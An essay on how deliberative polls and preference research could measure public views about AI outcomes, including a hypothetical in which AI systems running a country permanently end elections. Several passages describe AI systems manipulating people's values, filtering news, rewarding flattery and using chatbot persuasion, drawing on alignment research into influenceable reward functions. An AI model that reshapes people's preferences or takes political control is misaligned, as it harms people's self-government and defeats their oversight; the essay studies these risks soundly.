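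People's views can change a lot. In 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. According to Bzdek (2026), in *Can deliberation save democracy?*, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

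Most changes are smaller than in those two proposals. Hewitt and colleagues looked at 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The large shifts may also have come more from learning facts than from changes in values. The Republicans learned that undocumented immigrants pay some taxes and have low crime rates, and the Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. Such facts can change someone's mind about a policy without changing what she cares about. Organisers who want to know how deliberation affects values would have to ask about factual beliefs separately, before and after deliberation.

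An early exercise on AI risks involved less deliberation. Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how, in June 2023, 1,000 Americans repeatedly chose which of two statements mattered more for AI safety. They could also add their own statements. The top-ranked statement, which a participant had added, was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The lowest-ranked statement called for getting rid of regulations. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results, and six participants later met its staff.

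The exercise showed which statements people put first, but not whether thinking about AI changed anyone's mind, because nobody measured views before and after. A forum on AI glasses in November 2025 surveyed participants both before and after they discussed the topic. Meta, which sells such glasses, organised it with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). The 319 American participants received written and video briefings with arguments for and against each proposal, and could question a chatbot that answered only from the briefings. They then talked in small groups by video, while software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet participants and stepped in when people were rude. A control group answered both surveys without taking part in the forum.

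| Proposal | Support, before and after | Oppose, before and after | No opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process what is around the wearer and decide alone when to record | 18.2%, 16.0% | 54.7%, 72.7% | 13.3%, 3.9% |
| Glasses work out what to record but ask first | 41.3%, 46.0% | 29.4%, 32.9% | 14.9%, 4.4% |
| Glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5%, 85.5% | 8.5%, 3.4% | 10.0%, 1.9% |
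| No rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8%, 24.3% | 47.9%, 64.5% | 8.3%, 0.4% |
| Workplaces and schools set the rules for use there | 62.7%, 80.4% | 20.6%, 8.5% | 6.7%, 1.7% |

Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 percentage points, but support fell by only 2.2. The rest of the increase matches falls of 9.4 points in the share with no opinion and 6.4 points in the share in the middle. Individuals may have moved in other ways that cancel out, but the totals look more like people forming a view than abandoning one. People also formed views on glasses that ask first, but they split between support and opposition, and the average score hardly changed (from 5.57 to 5.61 out of 10).

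If about one American in ten has no opinion on who should control a pair of glasses, the share with no real opinion on L may be much larger. Stanford's other recent forums have also dealt with products and rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, and the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing.

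A forum on catastrophe could use the same design. Participants would first say how many deaths they consider as bad as L. They would then hear from people who have lived under dictatorships, from historians who study how such regimes end, and from critics who think that no form of government is worth thousands of lives, before answering again. The organisers should publish all the answers, because participants might split into two groups, one near 1,000 deaths and the other near 10 million, and an average would not describe either group.

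### Whether the organisers decide the result

Whoever runs a deliberation chooses the question, the briefings and the experts, and so could steer participants towards a convenient answer. The risk is greater when the organiser sells the product being discussed. During the forum on glasses, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%.

The choice of question is the hardest part to defend. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents. The Collective Intelligence Project removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, on the grounds that nobody could act on it, so people who held that view could not vote for it.

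Organisers can reply that they take precautions against bias. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefings for the forum on agents, and some also served as experts. Participants don't simply adopt the organisers' views. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements in its exercise, but participants wrote the five most popular. Meta's participants became more favourable towards AI but more opposed to glasses that record on their own and to a public free-for-all. An ordinary poll has the same problem, because the pollster also chooses the question, and respondents have less chance to notice what is missing.

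These replies are fairly convincing about bias in the answers, but they don't address questions that the organisers never ask. A control group doesn't help with that, since it answers the same questionnaire. A stronger safeguard would be to have two teams with opposite views on AI each write a questionnaire and briefings, and to assign each participant at random to one team's materials. If both groups give similar death tolls for L, the organisers' influence is probably small.

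AI systems could make deliberation easier, but they also influence the people deliberating. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups were randomly assigned to prepare in different ways. Groups whose members first reflected with a chatbot, which asked questions without pushing a view, had better discussions than groups whose members reflected alone or not at all. The differences were modest (0.27 and 0.31 standard deviations) and were in how well people argued, not in whether they reached better conclusions.

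Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models. Most discussed the proposals from the four deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, which suggests that talking with a model had some of the same effects as briefings and discussion. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, perhaps because that requires people to meet somebody who disagrees with them.

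Nobody had told those models to persuade. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots instructed to persuade voters moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. In follow-ups a month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

### When people come to like the outcome

Suppose a country hands its budget, courts and police to AI systems because they do the work well. The systems then permanently end elections. Nobody dies as a result. Thirty years later people are healthy, comfortable and content, and most say choosing a government was a chore.

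One participant in the 2023 meeting with OpenAI similarly worried that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, and so take away their control over their lives: "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot."

If people rated two ways of life from 0 to 10, once before the change and again thirty years after it, their ratings could show how much depends on whose values we use.

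| Whose values | Life with elections | Life under L |
|---|---|---|
| People today | 7 | 2 |
| People thirty years later | 5 | 8 |

L makes life 5 points worse by today's values and 3 points better by the later ones. Economists already have to combine the values of different people and generations, but in this case the outcome itself produces some of the values.

**Later values.** The people who live under L know what it is like, so there is good reason to listen to them. But if their verdict settles the matter, an AI system can make any outcome count as good by changing the survivors until they approve of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model in which the system's actions change the reward function that describes what a person wants. In this model, judging everything by the person's final values leaves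 the system free to influence her. The paper compares this to training language models on the ratings people give after reading an answer, which can reward flattery.

Philosophers had doubts about contentment long before such systems existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning one that changes, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. The fox's judgment would be less suspect if he could reach the grapes and still left them. Under L nobody can bring elections back, so nobody can show that they would refuse them, and contentment with L is therefore poor evidence in its favor.

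The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes taking part in political choices. By that standard, people under L have lost something important, however they feel.

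Not every adaptation is a loss. Someone who can no longer walk may find new work and new pleasures, and could rightly resent a philosopher who dismissed her satisfaction. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own assessment of such a preference determines whether it is a good one.

A compromise is to judge each year by the values people hold in that year. Suppose people under L keep their old values for ten years and then switch to the new ones. They lose 5 points a year during those ten years, or 50 points in total. After that they rate their lives at 8 instead of the 7 they would have given life with elections, a gain of 1 point a year. L makes up the loss 60 years from the start and is ahead from then on.

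Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of cases with two sets of values. A system that plans far enough ahead will change people's values if life after the change is better on average by the new values than life without the change is by the old ones. Planning only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but leaves others, such as the incentive to show people clickbait that they enjoy now and regret later.

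**Present values.** Judging L by what people want today gives the answer most readers probably expect, that it is a disaster. It also removes the incentive to win people's approval by changing their minds. But it ignores every later change of mind, including good ones. A man in 1850 who thought women should not vote would have counted his great-granddaughters' right to vote as a loss. Carroll and colleagues warn that AI systems built on a person's initial values could lock those values in and steer her back whenever she began to outgrow them.

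Judging outcomes by the values people would have developed without AI avoids fixing those values at one date. But nobody can observe those values, and people's views can also get worse without AI.

**Shared values.** A comparison could count only the considerations that matter to both generations, such as health, comfort and family. L might then be rated well, because the later generation doesn't care about self-government and so the comparison leaves it out. Under this method, an AI system could remove any objection by making people stop caring about the value behind it.

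A safer way is to accept only the verdicts on which both sets of values agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. If θ stands for a set of values the person could come to have, the system may follow a plan only if

expected value of the plan under θ ≥ expected value of doing nothing under θ, for every θ

Ending elections fails this test, because people today would lose 5 points. But thirty years later, a plan to restore elections would also fail, because people would lose 3 points by the values they hold then. So the test protects whichever arrangement is in place when somebody applies it. It can also forbid almost everything. If an AI system could make people hate vaccination, the test would forbid it from vaccinating anyone.

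**Informed endorsement.** The ratings in the table don't account for how people became content. They could have watched the AI systems govern fairly for thirty years and argued about it openly. Or the systems could have filtered the news and used chatbot companions to make people lose interest in politics, because protests were inconvenient. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can reverse our judgement of it even when the mathematics stays the same.

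Franklin and colleagues suggest that the ratings miss people's preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker's wish that she didn't want cigarettes, and about how their preferences are formed. Most people accept learning and deliberate self-improvement but object to influence they could not notice. Researchers could tell the contented population how its values had changed and ask whether it still stands by them. People who had seen good government and debated it would probably say yes. If people were furious to learn that their news had been filtered, their earlier contentment would deserve little weight.

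This standard handles the case best, but a thorough manipulator could defeat it. The AI systems might have taught people that manipulation is harmless, and those people would then calmly endorse what had happened to them. Someone also has to tell people the history, and it should not be the systems that changed them, because telling it is another chance to influence them.

Researchers could partly guard against this by asking people now which ways of changing their minds they would accept. In a choice experiment, one version of L could include open debate and another filtered news. Their answers would limit the methods of change but not the conclusions that later people may reach, and could not rule out methods nobody has thought of yet.

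### What preferences leave out

A milder form of the problem affects choices people already make. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that AI systems can satisfy wants that they helped to create, strengthen or narrow. If a companion app makes someone lonelier and then sells her more conversation, her subscription is weak evidence that the app makes her life better. Ruan would instead measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, but does not yet offer a formula.

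Advertisers have long shaped what people want without making all purchases meaningless, so the size of AI's effect matters. Researchers could estimate it by giving a random half of a sample access to an AI system and comparing what the two halves want a year later. They should also record people's views on outcomes such as L soon, because each year of heavy use makes it harder to know what people would have thought without AI.

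Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be an incomplete account of people's values even if no AI system influenced them. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Suppose two women both find L as bad as 60,000 deaths, one because she expects unelected rulers to let people die and the other because she thinks people should govern themselves. If both learn that the new rulers would run excellent hospitals, the first might lower her figure to almost nothing and the second might not change hers at all. Researchers couldn't have predicted this from the women's identical answers, so they should ask for reasons as well as rankings.

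In their view, preferences are information about what people care about, and AI developers should not treat them as the goal. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For L, such a standard might forbid any AI system to make elections impossible, and nobody would first have to work out how many deaths would be equally bad.

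The theoretical case for relying on preferences comes from John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the government too, ranks uncertain outcomes as expected utility theory requires, and that all of them agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option, the government does too. Harsanyi proved that the government must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

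U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof doesn't apply to people who cannot rank D, the outcome with 10,000 deaths, against L, because they have no utility function to put into the sum.

A more practical defence survives that objection: people usually know more about their own lives than officials do, and have more reason to get the answer right. This is much of why welfare economists treat preference satisfaction as a good but imperfect sign of welfare. Any policy on D and L also implies a trade-off rate, and if that rate doesn't come from the affected population, it comes from the preferences of whoever drew up the budget, the list of capabilities or the standard for AI systems. Defenders can also accept much of the criticism. They can use the preferences people form after deliberation, ask about more detailed options, such as L with excellent hospitals, and discard answers that rest on false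 beliefs.

That is a strong reason to use preferences as evidence, but a weaker reason to say that a good life consists of satisfying them. If the people of the contented country know everything about how they changed and still prefer life under L, a strict believer in preferences must say that they have lost nothing. Anyone who thinks they have lost something is relying on another standard and has to be able to defend it to them.
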